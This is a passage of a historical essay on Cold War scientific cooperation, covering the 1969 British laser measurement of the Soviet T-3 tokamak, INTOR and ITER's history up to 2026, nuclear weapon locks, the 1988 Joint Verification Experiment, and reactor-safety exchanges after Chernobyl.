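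But few people in 1956 thought fusion was commercially worthless. Homi Bhabha, who chaired the first Geneva conference on atomic energy, had predicted in 1955 that scientists would learn to control it within twenty years. Time's *Soviet-Controlled Fusion* reported that industrialists were as interested as physicists, and that the US Atomic Energy Commission was keeping the subject "rigidly secret". The British published their ZETA results when they thought the machine had succeeded, which is hard to explain if failure was the reason for openness.

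The difficulty of fusion also does little to explain why the Soviet Union opened up its research in 1956. The pinch had been disappointing Soviet physicists since 1952, and secrecy can continue through inertia long after the reason for it has gone, so somebody with authority had to end it. Kurchatov had that authority because he had led the project that built the Soviet bomb, and his lecture suited Khrushchev's policy of peaceful coexistence. According to ITER's history of the episode, neither archives nor memoirs satisfactorily explain the sudden openness. It suggests that Kurchatov doubted whether any one country could solve the problem alone, and that he enjoyed showing the British how advanced Soviet science was. Because fusion had not produced quick results, the Soviet Union gave up little by being open, but its diplomacy and Kurchatov's own wishes probably explain the timing.

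The opening had limits. Mikhail Ioffe had shown how to stabilise plasma in another type of magnetic trap, and American physicists successfully nominated him for the Ford Prize. Soviet authorities ordered him to refuse it, which soured his relations with colleagues abroad.

### The T-3 claim

For ten years after Geneva, most machines performed badly because plasma leaked across the magnetic field. The leakage rate matched a formula by the American physicist David Bohm, in which losses increase with temperature. If the formula applied to every machine, a practical reactor would be impossible. At a 1965 conference at Culham, Britain's new fusion laboratory, Artsimovich reported that Soviet tokamaks held their heat almost ten times longer than the formula predicted. Spitzer, who summed up the experimental results, did not think this proved that tokamaks were an exception.

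Artsimovich and the Soviet team made a much larger claim in August 1968, when they reported at a conference in Novosibirsk that T-3 had reached about 10 million degrees and confined its plasma for more than 10 milliseconds. That was ten times longer than any other fusion machine had managed, according to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*.

Many Western physicists did not believe the temperature the Soviet team reported. The team had worked it out indirectly, from the magnetic and electrical behaviour of the plasma as a whole. With this method, a small number of very fast electrons could make a fairly cool plasma look hot. ZETA had also shown how easily an experienced team could report a false temperature.

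Artsimovich invited Sebastian "Bas" Pease, the director of Culham, to send a team to Moscow to measure the temperature of the plasma in T-3. The British laboratory had spent about five years learning to make such measurements with a laser, and its physicists would bring their own equipment. The Soviets would get a confirmation that sceptics would trust, and the British could try their method on the best plasma in the world. Both sides also took a risk. A low reading would have humiliated the Soviet programme in front of its competitors, and the British would be working inside an institute central to Soviet nuclear research.

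The team was British, and no American took part. Nicol Peacock, an expert on the light that plasmas emit, went with Peter Wilcock, Mike Forrest, the 27-year-old Derek Robinson and the technician Harry Jones. They needed clearance from the highest levels of the British government, according to UKAEA's *Mission to Moscow*, and took five tonnes of equipment.

They settled in at the Kurchatov Institute in the spring of 1969. T-3 had no openings for a laser, so they had to cut into the ring to fit windows. They also had to set up benches that would not shake and align the beam through many lenses and mirrors. Technical problems delayed them and their hosts grew impatient. Forrest remembered that "nerves were getting frayed". He also remembered that officials took the team to the Bolshoi Ballet and that strangers in the street warned them about frostbite.

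### Measuring temperature with scattered light

The method, called Thomson scattering, relies on the way electrons scatter light. A moving electron slightly changes the wavelength of the light it scatters, just as a siren changes pitch when an ambulance passes. The light becomes bluer if the electron is approaching the detector and redder if it is receding. A hot plasma contains electrons moving quickly in every direction, so a laser beam of a single colour comes out as a broad band of colours, which widens as the electrons get hotter.

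The width at 10 million degrees is easy to estimate. The typical speed *v* of an electron along any one direction depends on the temperature *T*, the electron's mass *m* and Boltzmann's constant *k*, which converts temperature into energy:

*v* = √(*kT*/*m*) = √(1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 10⁷ ÷ 9.11 × 10⁻³¹) ≈ 1.23 × 10⁷ metres per second

That is about 4.1 per cent of the speed of light, *c*. For light that scatters through an angle *θ*, the typical change in wavelength is:

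Δ*λ* = *λ* × 2 sin(*θ*/2) × *v*/*c*

A ruby laser produces deep red light with a wavelength *λ* of 694 nanometres (billionths of a metre). If the detector looks at right angles to the beam, 2 sin(*θ*/2) is 1.41, so:

Δ*λ* ≈ 694 × 1.41 × 0.041 ≈ 40 nanometres

About two-thirds of the scattered light would therefore fall between 654 and 734 nanometres, from orange-red to the edge of the infrared. This estimate ignores a small correction from relativity. At 1 million degrees the electrons would move about three times more slowly, and the typical change in wavelength would be only 13 nanometres, so even a rough measurement could show whether the Soviet claim was wrong by a factor of ten.

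Measuring the scattered light also resolved the objection about fast electrons. A few fast electrons would have added a faint glow far from the laser's colour but left the main band narrow. The whole band was wide, so the plasma's electrons had to be generally hot.

The main difficulty was detecting the scattered light. At the densities in T-3, each centimetre of plasma scatters only about one in 75 billion of the photons passing through it, and the plasma also emits its own light. The team therefore needed a very powerful laser pulse and had to keep stray reflections out of the detector.

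By early August 1969 the British had aimed the laser into 88 plasma shots, and most of the temperatures they measured were around 10 million degrees. Robinson presented the results at a workshop in Dubna, near Moscow. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), published in *Nature* that November, gave a range of 100 to 1,000 electronvolts, or about 1 million to 12 million degrees. These figures agreed with those from other methods wherever the team could compare them. The experiment showed that Artsimovich had reported his machine's results honestly. It did not show that T-3 was close to being a reactor, because it confirmed the temperature of the electrons, and fusion depends on the temperature of the nuclei.

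### How American laboratories responded

Princeton decided at once to convert its largest stellarator, the Model C, into a tokamak, and within six months the rebuilt machine had matched T-3. Other laboratories in the United States, Europe and Japan also took up tokamaks. By 1970 several American and European laboratories were ending other lines of fusion research.

The United States gained a great deal from this episode while giving up almost nothing. It adopted a Soviet invention that British scientists had tested. Artsimovich had also lectured on tokamaks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the spring of 1969, which helped start American work on them. American laboratories had more money and better equipment to develop the design. In 1975 the Kurchatov Institute and Princeton each started up a large tokamak. Three years later the Princeton machine, which used beams of fast atoms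 for extra heating, reached about 8,000 electronvolts, or more than 90 million degrees.

In *Comparative Assessment of World Research Efforts on Magnetic Confinement Fusion*, a review for the US government, Davidson, Hazeltine and colleagues (1990) judged that by 1990 the Soviet programme had become the weakest of the world's four large ones in most areas. They also expected the United States to fall behind Western Europe and Japan. Judged by relative gains, the Soviet Union had done badly out of inviting the British, but keeping T-3's results in doubt would not have given Soviet laboratories the money and industrial support they lacked. The next head of the Soviet programme understood that foreign interest helped these laboratories at home.

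### INTOR

Evgeny Velikhov became head of the Soviet fusion program after Artsimovich died in 1973. That year, Nixon and Brezhnev signed an agreement on atomic energy that included fusion. The next large step was the International Tokamak Reactor (INTOR), a joint study of a machine bigger than any the participants were building at home.

Sources closer to the events date INTOR's start to 1978, though ITER's obituary of Gorbachev says 1973, apparently because it conflates the Nixon–Brezhnev agreement with what followed. The Soviet Union proposed an international reactor in spring 1978, after the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had asked for ways to expand cooperation. Pease, who had sent the British team to Moscow, chaired the June meeting in Vienna that recommended a regular workshop. ITER's *INTOR* dates the steering committee's first meeting to 23 November 1978, and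 a report by the Government of Canada (1979) describes the workshop as still defining the project during 1979.

The steering group met in Vienna two to four times a year and gave what one Japanese participant called "homework" to teams in the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and Western Europe. Over about a decade, hundreds of people worked on problems such as magnet coils and ways to produce tritium inside the reactor. They worked mostly in their home countries, on paper, and their governments had not promised to build anything.

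Each partner also had its own large tokamak to finish, so INTOR was, in the same participant's words, "a kind of safety net" in case the next machine proved too expensive for one country. Physics Today reported in 1980 that American engineers at Oak Ridge were designing a national machine with much the same aims. Andrei Kukushkin of the Kurchatov Institute had believed in INTOR, but after three years he felt the work was going round in circles. INTOR never became a detailed engineering design, but it gave the four programmes a shared technical picture of the next reactor and a group of people who knew one another, and both helped when a political opportunity came.

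### Velikhov's proposal and the Geneva summit

Velikhov and Mikhail Gorbachev had known each other since they were students at Moscow State University. Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985 and prepared to visit France that autumn. Velikhov recalled in an interview for ITER, *Evgeny Velikhov* (Petrov 2015), that scientists were discussing two ideas for a joint project, a giant particle accelerator and a fusion reactor, and that he decided to take the fusion idea to Gorbachev. He first tried it out on Michael Roberts of the US Department of Energy in a Vienna restaurant, and Roberts was sure that nothing would come of it.

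Gorbachev and the French president, François Mitterrand, both liked the proposal. Velikhov thought fusion suited Gorbachev because it was one of the fields in which Soviet scientists could work with any country as equals. He also said he had used foreign interest to strengthen his own programme. These ordinary motives made the proposal more credible, because the Soviet Union would benefit even if it had no larger plan to end the Cold War.

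In Washington, Alvin Trivelpiece at the Department of Energy and Jack Matlock, a senior adviser on Soviet affairs, supported the idea. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and one of his senior officials, Richard Perle, opposed it. Velikhov remembered Perle asking, "What do we need your nuclear fusion for?" Other opponents feared that the project would help the Soviet military and give away secrets from the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield. Charles Newstead, a physicist at the State Department, remembered shouting matches in the White House Situation Room. ITER's *Conceived in Geneva, born in Reykjavik, baptized in Vienna* reports that he ended one argument by saying that he had a doctorate in physics and his opponents did not.

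The doctorate did not settle the matter, because the objection had some technical basis. Fusion laboratories developed powerful microwave sources, particle beams and superconducting magnets, and the missile shield's planners were studying beam weapons. But Davidson and colleagues later listed microwave heating of plasma as one of the few exceptions to the general weakness of Soviet work, so in that field the Americans could gain knowledge as well as give it away. The published accounts come almost entirely from people who wanted the project, so the Pentagon's case may have been stronger than it appears in them.

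Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva on 19 and 20 November 1985. The last of thirteen points in their joint statement called for "the widest practicable development of international cooperation" in fusion. This point specified no machine, site or budget, which made it easy to accept. William Martin, then a senior official at the National Security Council, later called it the only tangible product of the summit. The two leaders repeated the commitment at their next meeting, in Reykjavik in October 1986, and Japan and the European Community's atomic agency, Euratom, joined the planning. In March 1987 the four parties named the machine ITER, short for International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor.

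### Four equal partners

The first joint design work began in 1988 at Garching, near Munich, under IAEA auspices. Unlike INTOR, ITER had a central team. The partners divided the senior posts carefully. An American chaired the governing council, a Soviet scientist chaired the technical advisory committee, a Japanese managing director ran the work and the Europeans provided the site. Each party led one of the four project units and two of the eight engineering units. Each also spent the equivalent of $16–18 million a year, about half on the design and half on supporting research, according to Davidson and colleagues. This was a much larger share of the Soviet fusion budget than of the other parties' budgets.

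The agreement left the partners free, after three years, to build the machine together, build it separately or in smaller groups, or drop it, according to *A Star Is Waiting to Be Born*, a 1988 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times. The article estimated that construction would cost $4–7 billion and take five to seven years. On that timetable, ITER would have started up around the end of the 1990s.

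The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and Russia took its place in the project. In 1992 the four parties began a detailed engineering design, with Velikhov as chairman of the council. The machine they had designed by 1998 would have cost about $10 billion. Some American physicists doubted that it would perform as planned, and Congress, which had already been cutting the domestic fusion budget, refused to continue. The United States, which had entered the agreement in 1985 despite the Pentagon's fears, withdrew in a dispute over money. Rivalry with Moscow cannot explain the withdrawal, because relations were better than they had been for most of the Cold War.

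The remaining partners redesigned ITER as a smaller machine at about half the cost. The United States returned in 2003, when China and South Korea also joined, and India followed in 2005. In November 2006 the seven members signed the treaty to build ITER. Europe, as the host, pays almost half the construction cost, and the other six split the rest equally. The members contribute mostly by making components, which lets each government spend the money in its own country's factories and acquire the skills.

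### ITER in 2026

Twenty years after the treaty, ITER has not produced a plasma. Under the schedule adopted in 2016, the machine was to run its first test in 2025 and reach full fusion power in 2035. In 2024 the managers proposed a new plan, in which research operations start in 2035 with deuterium alone and tritium experiments come later. According to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*, the plan moved the end of the project from 2042 to 2059.

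Costs have also grown. By 2018 the European Union's construction costs were 82 per cent above the 2010 estimates, according to Research Professional News' *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors' concerns* (2018). In October 2025 the EU's auditors put Europe's contribution at €25.8 billion, €4.2 billion more than before, and questioned whether the EU could meet its commitments (Feore, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*, 2026). Nobody can give a reliable total for all seven members, because most of them contribute parts rather than money, and the parts cost different amounts to make in different countries.

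Construction has gone better since the reset, although managers are measuring progress against a schedule they had just extended by ten years. The reactor's inner chamber consists of nine sections, and workers installed the sixth in July 2026, almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They lowered the seventh into place on 25 and 26 November with less than 5 centimetres to spare on each side. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the last two are due by the second quarter of 2027.

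Russia remains a full member of ITER despite its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That June, the White House announced it would wind down research with Russian state institutions, but it had no authority to remove Russia from ITER, as Ambrose reported for the American Physical Society. In November 2022, Russia shipped a magnet nine metres wide to the site (Euronews, *Despite tensions, Russia is shipping a giant magnet to France*, 2022). Representatives of all seven members, including Russia and the United States, attended the ITER council in June 2026, according to ITER (2026).

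The project's legal form explains much of this. ITER's rules do not allow members to expel another member, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, could by contrast let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire, and it formally cut ties in 2024. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* reports that about 90 scientists found new affiliations so that they could stay, while the laboratory and its partners had to cover Russia's planned contributions. Russia would be harder still to replace at ITER, because it is responsible for 25 of the machine's systems.

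European Pravda's *The unpeaceful atom* (2026) argues that ITER has become an exception to the sanctions on Russia, and that membership gives the country access to advanced technology, some of it dual-use. Russian accounts support part of this complaint. Russian state outlet Sputnik's *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026) quotes the head of the Kurchatov Institute as saying that Russians will take several posts in ITER's management. It also cites a view that the greatest benefit to Russia has been a superconductor industry of its own. This shows a civilian industrial gain, but it is much less clear how much that gain has helped the Russian military.

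### What the cooperation produced

The scientific exchange has been a success. Open publication gave every country the tokamak design, and the 1969 measurement saved the world's laboratories years of argument over whether it worked. The exchange also cost little until the partners decided to build a machine together.

ITER's record is more mixed. In an article for the fortieth anniversary of the 1985 Geneva summit, ITER calls the promise on fusion one of the few from the summit to have been "fully realized". This is fair if the promise was to cooperate, since the project has continued through the Soviet collapse, an American withdrawal and a war in Europe. But the joint statement referred to obtaining an energy source, which ITER has not done. Even if ITER works as planned, it will be an experiment and will not supply electricity.

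Dividing ITER's parts among seven members made the machine harder to assemble, but manufacturing faults, welding problems and the pandemic also contributed to the delays. No country has built a comparable reactor alone, so it is unclear how much of the delay international management caused. The members' equal status and their right to make components kept them in the project, but also made the machine more complicated and slower to build.

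Commercial competition may now strain the arrangement more than the Cold War did. On 2 December 2026 the European Commission published a strategy to turn its publicly funded fusion research into an industrial advantage. It aims to have rules and financing for commercial plants in place by 2034. For most of the past seventy years, governments could share fusion results because nobody expected to sell fusion electricity soon. If companies come close to selling it, the members will have a stronger reason to keep their best results to themselves.

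## Nuclear safety: weapon locks, test measurement and reactors

Fusion research began inside the Soviet bomb programme but had little to do with weapons by the time foreigners took part. The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated on the safety of nuclear weapons and reactors, where the people with the most useful knowledge often had the most to hide. In the 1960s, American officials told the Soviets about a lock for warheads. In 1988, the two countries measured each other's nuclear tests and agreed to compare how they regulated and ran nuclear power stations.

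### How weapon locks came about

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a device that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States developed it because it did not fully trust its own side. By 1960 it had placed nuclear weapons in several European countries, including some for allied forces to use in a war. Only the president could legally authorise their use, but the law could not stop someone with access to a weapon. Documents at the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that officials feared "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one". Kennedy stopped sending more weapons to the allies until there were plans to install locks.

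In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe. The file containing the order, The President and the Bomb's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962), includes a crash programme drawn up by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner.

The armed forces strongly opposed the locks. The computer scientist Bellovin (2004) explains in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* that officers resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted and feared that a lock might fail in wartime. They accepted the locks when they saw that they could keep locked weapons closer to the front, because Soviet troops who captured one could not fire it. Installation was still slow, and some American weapons in Greece or Turkey had no locks in 1974.

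The American government keeps the design of its nuclear weapon locks secret, but Bellovin inferred how they probably work from published engineering papers. A warhead explodes only if enough electrical energy reaches its detonators. The lock probably interrupts a path this energy must take and completes it when someone enters the code. Recent codes have 6 or 12 digits, and too many wrong attempts permanently disable the weapon.

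A separate device guards against accidents by blocking the firing circuit until it receives a particular sequence of 24 binary signals. There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, such sequences, so a fire or a crash is very unlikely to produce the right one by chance. Unlike the code for a lock, which must be secret because the lock has to stop a person, the sequence is not secret, because secrecy would not make an accidental match less likely.

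The United States could therefore explain the general idea of either device without helping anyone set off an American weapon. Fitting a lock into a particular warhead was more sensitive, because the engineer had to know how that warhead fired.

### What Washington told Moscow

American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch threatened both countries. It would have killed Americans whichever country was ahead in the arms race. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, partly for a Soviet audience. He explained what the locks were for but withheld the circuit designs and the codes.

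Accounts differ on what the Soviets did with the idea. Bellovin writes that the United States offered them the technology in 1971 and that they declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people". In that system, the army, the KGB and a political officer shared control of the weapons. Bellovin gives no source for the offer, and according to other accounts the Soviet Union developed a similar lock. These accounts may both be right, since the Soviets could have refused American technology, built their own locks and still kept political officers involved.

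The two governments signed a formal agreement on nuclear accidents on 30 September 1971. It came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, where, according to the Federation of American Scientists, one working group dealt with nuclear incidents and another with the direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), the agreement was needed because a technical fault, a human error or an unauthorised act could start a nuclear war despite the most elaborate precautions.

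According to the parliamentarians' network PNND, each side promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, to notify the other at once of any incident that might lead to war, and to give advance notice of missile launches beyond its own territory in the other's direction. But each government decided for itself which safeguards were necessary. Neither had to show the other its weapon locks or had any way to check whether the other had kept its promise.

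No weapon had exploded without authorization when Kennedy ordered the locks or when McNaughton described them. The Cuban missile crisis, two months before the speech, may have made Soviet officials more willing to listen, but fear of an accident had already been enough for Washington to order its own locks.

### Know-how that documents cannot carry

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asked why the United States shared such technology with some nuclear states and not with others. Ding compared American dealings with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, Russia and China in the 1990s, and Pakistan around 2000. The United States had reason to want each country's weapons secure, so self-interest alone cannot explain the different results.

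Ding's explanation depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that experts acquire by doing a job and cannot fully write down. Christopher Kraft had similarly said that nobody could build an Apollo by reading a book. A simple safety technology needs little tacit knowledge, so one country can explain it to another in a speech or a paper. For a complicated one, experts from both countries have to work together, ask questions and look at equipment. That contact may expose the design of a weapon, and the country receiving help may fear that its helper is spying or planting a fault. Ding argues that governments therefore share complicated safety technology only if their scientists already trust one another.

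Sharing locks with the Soviet Union in the 1960s did not require such trust, because the United States was passing on a basic idea. By the 1990s, locks and other protections had become more complicated. American and Russian weapon scientists had begun to work together, and from 1994 they ran a joint programme on warhead safety and security. China asked for help with locks in the early 1990s, before its weapon laboratories had an exchange with the American ones, and the United States refused for fear of revealing too much about its own designs. Pakistani officials worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let the United States disable their weapons.

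American help to France shows how experts could share know-how without handing over a design. In the early 1970s French scientists described their work on locks to American colleagues, who told them when they were on the wrong track. This took long conversations between people who understood both the devices and the limits on what they could say.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the locks in an argument about AI and treats earlier contact between experts as important to the Soviet case as well. Ding's distinction is more convincing for the 1960s, since McNaughton could describe a lock to people he had never met. RAND also reports that American policymakers objected to sharing at all because they feared that Pakistan, once it had better control over its weapons, would keep them at a higher state of readiness and so increase the overall danger.

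Four cases cannot establish how much trust between scientists mattered. American scientists were more familiar with Russia in the 1990s than with China, but Russia was also friendlier and much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, and Washington feared that someone would steal Russian warheads. Any of these might have led the United States to share more. Ding's argument best explains what a transfer requires once governments want it.

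### The dispute over test yields

The American and Russian weapon scientists of the 1990s had first worked together because of an unratified treaty. In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. The United States did not ratify it for sixteen years, because the two sides could not agree on how to verify the size of a test.

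Seismologists could estimate the size of an explosion from the waves it sent through the Earth. The usual formula relates the magnitude *m* of those waves to the yield *Y* in kilotons:

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

The value of *b* is roughly 0.75, while *a* depends on the rock at and beneath the test site. The hard, old rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, carried waves better than the warmer rock under Nevada, so an explosion of the same size produced a stronger signal. If *a* were 0.3 higher at Semipalatinsk, an analyst who used the Nevada figure would overestimate a Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A permitted 100-kiloton test would then look like a 250-kiloton violation. The United States suspected the Soviets of exceeding the limit, but that suspicion depended partly on how much its analysts corrected for the rock.

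The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields at the test site instead. Its preferred method, CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole close to the weapon. As the shock wave spread through the rock, it crushed and shortened the cable. An instrument on the surface sent electrical pulses down the cable and timed their echoes, which showed how far the shock had travelled at each moment.

A more powerful explosion drives the shock outwards faster. Distance and time both scale with the cube root of the yield, so in the same rock, the shock from an explosion eight times as powerful behaves the same way at twice the distance and after twice the time (∛8 = 2). Physicists could therefore compare the measured curve with those expected for different yields to estimate the yield. They needed to know about the rock around the weapon, but not about the thousands of kilometres of Earth between the test and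 a distant seismometer.

This method was intrusive. Foreign specialists had to come to the site before the test and place equipment near a live nuclear device, whose electrical signals might reveal something about its design. Seismometers could be much farther away.

### Private seismologists in Kazakhstan

The first American scientists to reach the Soviet test site area had no government posts. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration did not want to stop testing, and suggested that the Soviets might still be carrying out small tests. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, proposed that private scientists monitor both countries' sites. In May 1986 the organisation signed an agreement with the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who had also promoted the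 joint fusion reactor.

Velikhov told the Americans to come back while the opportunity lasted. Cochran recalled in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025) that by July they had brought 20 tons of seismic equipment to Kazakhstan. In 1987 the Soviets set off a 20-ton chemical explosion at the test site to show visiting members of Congress what instruments about 100 kilometres away would detect. The Americans repeated the demonstration in Nevada the next year, after some difficulty persuading their own government to admit Soviet seismologists.

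This project addressed whether anyone could hide a test, a separate question from the treaty dispute over the size of declared tests. Cochran and the physicist Frank von Hippel credit the project with reviving congressional interest in a complete test ban. They may overstate its effect, since they were recalling their own work and a friend who had just died. The project did show that the Soviet government would admit American instruments before the two governments had agreed on any official experiment.

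### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1987 specialists from the two countries' weapon laboratories went to Geneva to help the diplomats with the 1974 treaty. The specialists proposed to settle the argument over which method was accurate by trying the methods on two real explosions. The governments agreed to the plan that December, and Secretary of State George Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed the detailed agreement in Moscow in May 1988.

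The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, both teams were present at each explosion with their own monitoring equipment. Sceptical British visitors had similarly brought their own laser to the T-3 tokamak in 1969 to test a Soviet result. In 1988, both countries hosted visitors, and the teams were measuring nuclear weapons explosions.

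Each side had to reveal the yield of one explosion, the rock around it and much about how it prepared a test. Neither had to reveal the design of its device, because the measurement gave only the strength of the explosion. The agreement also covered only one explosion in each country, so a security mistake would not have exposed a whole testing programme.

In his statement of 17 August 1988 (Reagan Library), Reagan presented the experiment as a way to agree on effective verification. In his September statement (Reagan Library), after the second test, he said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use. His administration had favoured the method from the start, so its verdict is weak evidence that the Soviets had nothing to fear from the cable. Their acceptance of on-site measurement of large tests in the treaty's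 new verification rules is better evidence. Those rules allowed both sides to ratify the treaty in 1990.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also describes the experiments as a way for each country's experts to assess the other's methods. The experiments settled a sixteen-year dispute, but the new rules were little used. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, two months before the treaty came into force, and the United States began a moratorium in 1992.

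Participants thought the personal contact mattered more. In the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, called the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists the main result. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of one of the two Soviet weapon laboratories, said that the teams built trust gradually and that their later work together depended on it. Both men were recalling an experience they enjoyed, but the later programme on warhead security supports their accounts. American and Russian participants agree that cooperation between the weapon laboratories began with the experiment and the Geneva talks.

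In a private experiment in 1989, Soviet and American teams tested their detectors on a Soviet warhead aboard the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. Gorbachev had announced that Soviet scientists could detect nuclear weapons on ships from kilometres away, which would have made it possible to verify a limit on sea-launched missiles. The physicist Roald Sagdeev doubted it, and Velikhov admitted he had told Gorbachev before anyone had checked the calculation. Cochran told Peace Magazine that the detector behind the Soviet claim failed. A detector on a Soviet helicopter picked up neutrons from the warhead at 70 metres, while the American detector had to be almost on top of it.

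The two governments began measuring nuclear tests together without an accident to prompt them. They needed a leader in Moscow who would allow foreigners onto the test sites and a treaty that both governments had a reason to finish.

### Reactor safety after Chernobyl

American and Soviet experts exchanged information about reactor safety for years until the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan stopped them. The talks resumed only after Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985, according to *Melting Ice with the Peaceful Atom* by Thomas Wellock, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American power reactors. The two governments had chosen to talk again five months before the Chernobyl accident made the subject urgent.

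On 26 April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. Reactors of its type used graphite to sustain the nuclear reaction and water to carry away the heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons, but it absorbed fewer when it boiled. This could speed up the reaction, and the extra heat could then boil more water. The control rods also had graphite ends that could briefly increase the power in part of the reactor as the rods went in, so the operators' attempt to shut it down made matters worse.

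Radioactive material spread across much of Europe. Hans Blix, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that "a radiation cloud doesn't know international boundaries". That August a Soviet delegation gave foreign experts in Vienna a long and unusually detailed account of the accident, though the delegation mostly blamed the operators and said less about the design faults. After meeting American specialists, the Soviet atomic energy official Andronik Petrosyants hoped they had "broken the ice of mistrust".

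Even after the accident, Soviet experts were not eager for a formal agreement. In March 1987 the NRC commissioner Frederick Bernthal led a team around Soviet facilities, including two undamaged reactors at Chernobyl. Their hosts showed little interest in cooperating on safety and agreed only to more talks.

American military representatives also strongly opposed the cooperation. Carol Kessler, who worked for the NRC and the State Department, remembered an officer standing on a chair at a meeting of government agencies and telling the negotiators they were "ruining the lives of our grandchildren". Some officials suspected a Soviet trap. Kessler's side won the argument, and her account leaves out any technical case the officer may have had. There was at least some reason for caution, because reactor expertise has both civilian and military uses. Soviet engineers had developed the Chernobyl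 type from reactors that made plutonium for bombs.

Reagan and Gorbachev overcame the resistance on both sides by jointly calling for an agreement at their December 1987 summit. On 26 April 1988, the second anniversary of the Chernobyl accident, NRC chairman Lando Zech and his Soviet counterpart signed a memorandum at the State Department. It set up a joint coordinating committee and ten working groups on safety regulation, reactor operations, research and radiation protection.

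To do useful work on these subjects, the Soviets had to show foreigners how they ran their power stations and where their reactors were weak. The Americans had less to reveal, because the NRC already regulated their civilian industry largely in public. The working groups covered only civilian safety, so neither country had to open the reactors that made material for its weapons.

The memorandum's effect on regulation is easier to trace than its effect on the reactors themselves. Soviet engineers began modifying the remaining Chernobyl-type reactors soon after the accident, well before the working groups met. Wellock emphasises a later effect. The NRC signed similar agreements with other Soviet-bloc countries, and when communist rule ended there, those countries had reactors below Western safety standards and no regulators like the NRC. The agency could use its existing official contacts to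 urge them to adopt Western standards and establish their own regulators.

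## What survived when relations broke down, 1979–1985

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 disrupted the talks on reactor safety and much other joint work. Over the next four years, the United States cut back most of the work under the eleven agreements of 1972–74. The cuts were uneven, so these years are a good test of how well cooperation can be insulated from political conflict.

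### Four shocks and the American response

Cooperation began to decline before the invasion of Afghanistan. In May 1977 the two countries agreed to study docking the American Space Shuttle with a Soviet Salyut station, perhaps in 1981, but the plan gradually lapsed. By 1978, amid disputes over human rights, the White House doubted that it wanted another expensive joint mission, according to *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, a chapter of a 1985 study for Congress.

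After the invasion of Afghanistan, Washington cut funding and support for all eleven agreements. It suspended agricultural cooperation completely in January 1980 and told agencies to pursue only work of substantial benefit to the United States. That month the Soviet authorities exiled Andrei Sakharov, whose ideas had led to the tokamak, to the closed city of Gorky. His exile especially angered American scientists, many of whom organised their own protests.

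In December 1981 the Polish government imposed martial law. Ronald Reagan held Moscow responsible and announced that the agreements on space, energy, and science and technology would expire the following year. His administration then changed course, and in January 1983 a presidential directive, NSDD-75, said that the United States should not "further dismantle the framework of exchanges".

This new policy was tested in September 1983, when the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner. Reagan refused to extend the transportation agreement so long as the Soviets "threaten the safety of civil aviation", and the head of the National Institutes of Health cancelled a visit to Moscow. But American and Soviet researchers still sailed together that November to study pollution over the Pacific, and joint particle physics experiments continued into 1984.

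### The eleven agreements

A State Department report from about early 1984, in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements* folders, compared exchanges in 1979 and 1982. The table combines that report's figures with the renewal dates in a 1983 report to Congress.

| Agreement | What happened to it | American participation in 1982, as a share of 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Lapsed in May 1982 | No figure |
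| Energy | Lapsed in June 1982 | 0% |
| Science and technology | Lapsed in July 1982 | 11% |
| Transportation | Due to expire in June 1983; renewal talks ended that September | 50% |
| World ocean | Renewed in 1981 for three years | 5% |
| Agriculture | Renewed in June 1983 for five years | 21% |
| Environment | Extended to May 1987 | 45% |
| Medical science and health | Extended to May 1987 | 54%, with artificial heart research |
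| Artificial heart research | Extended to June 1987 | Included above |
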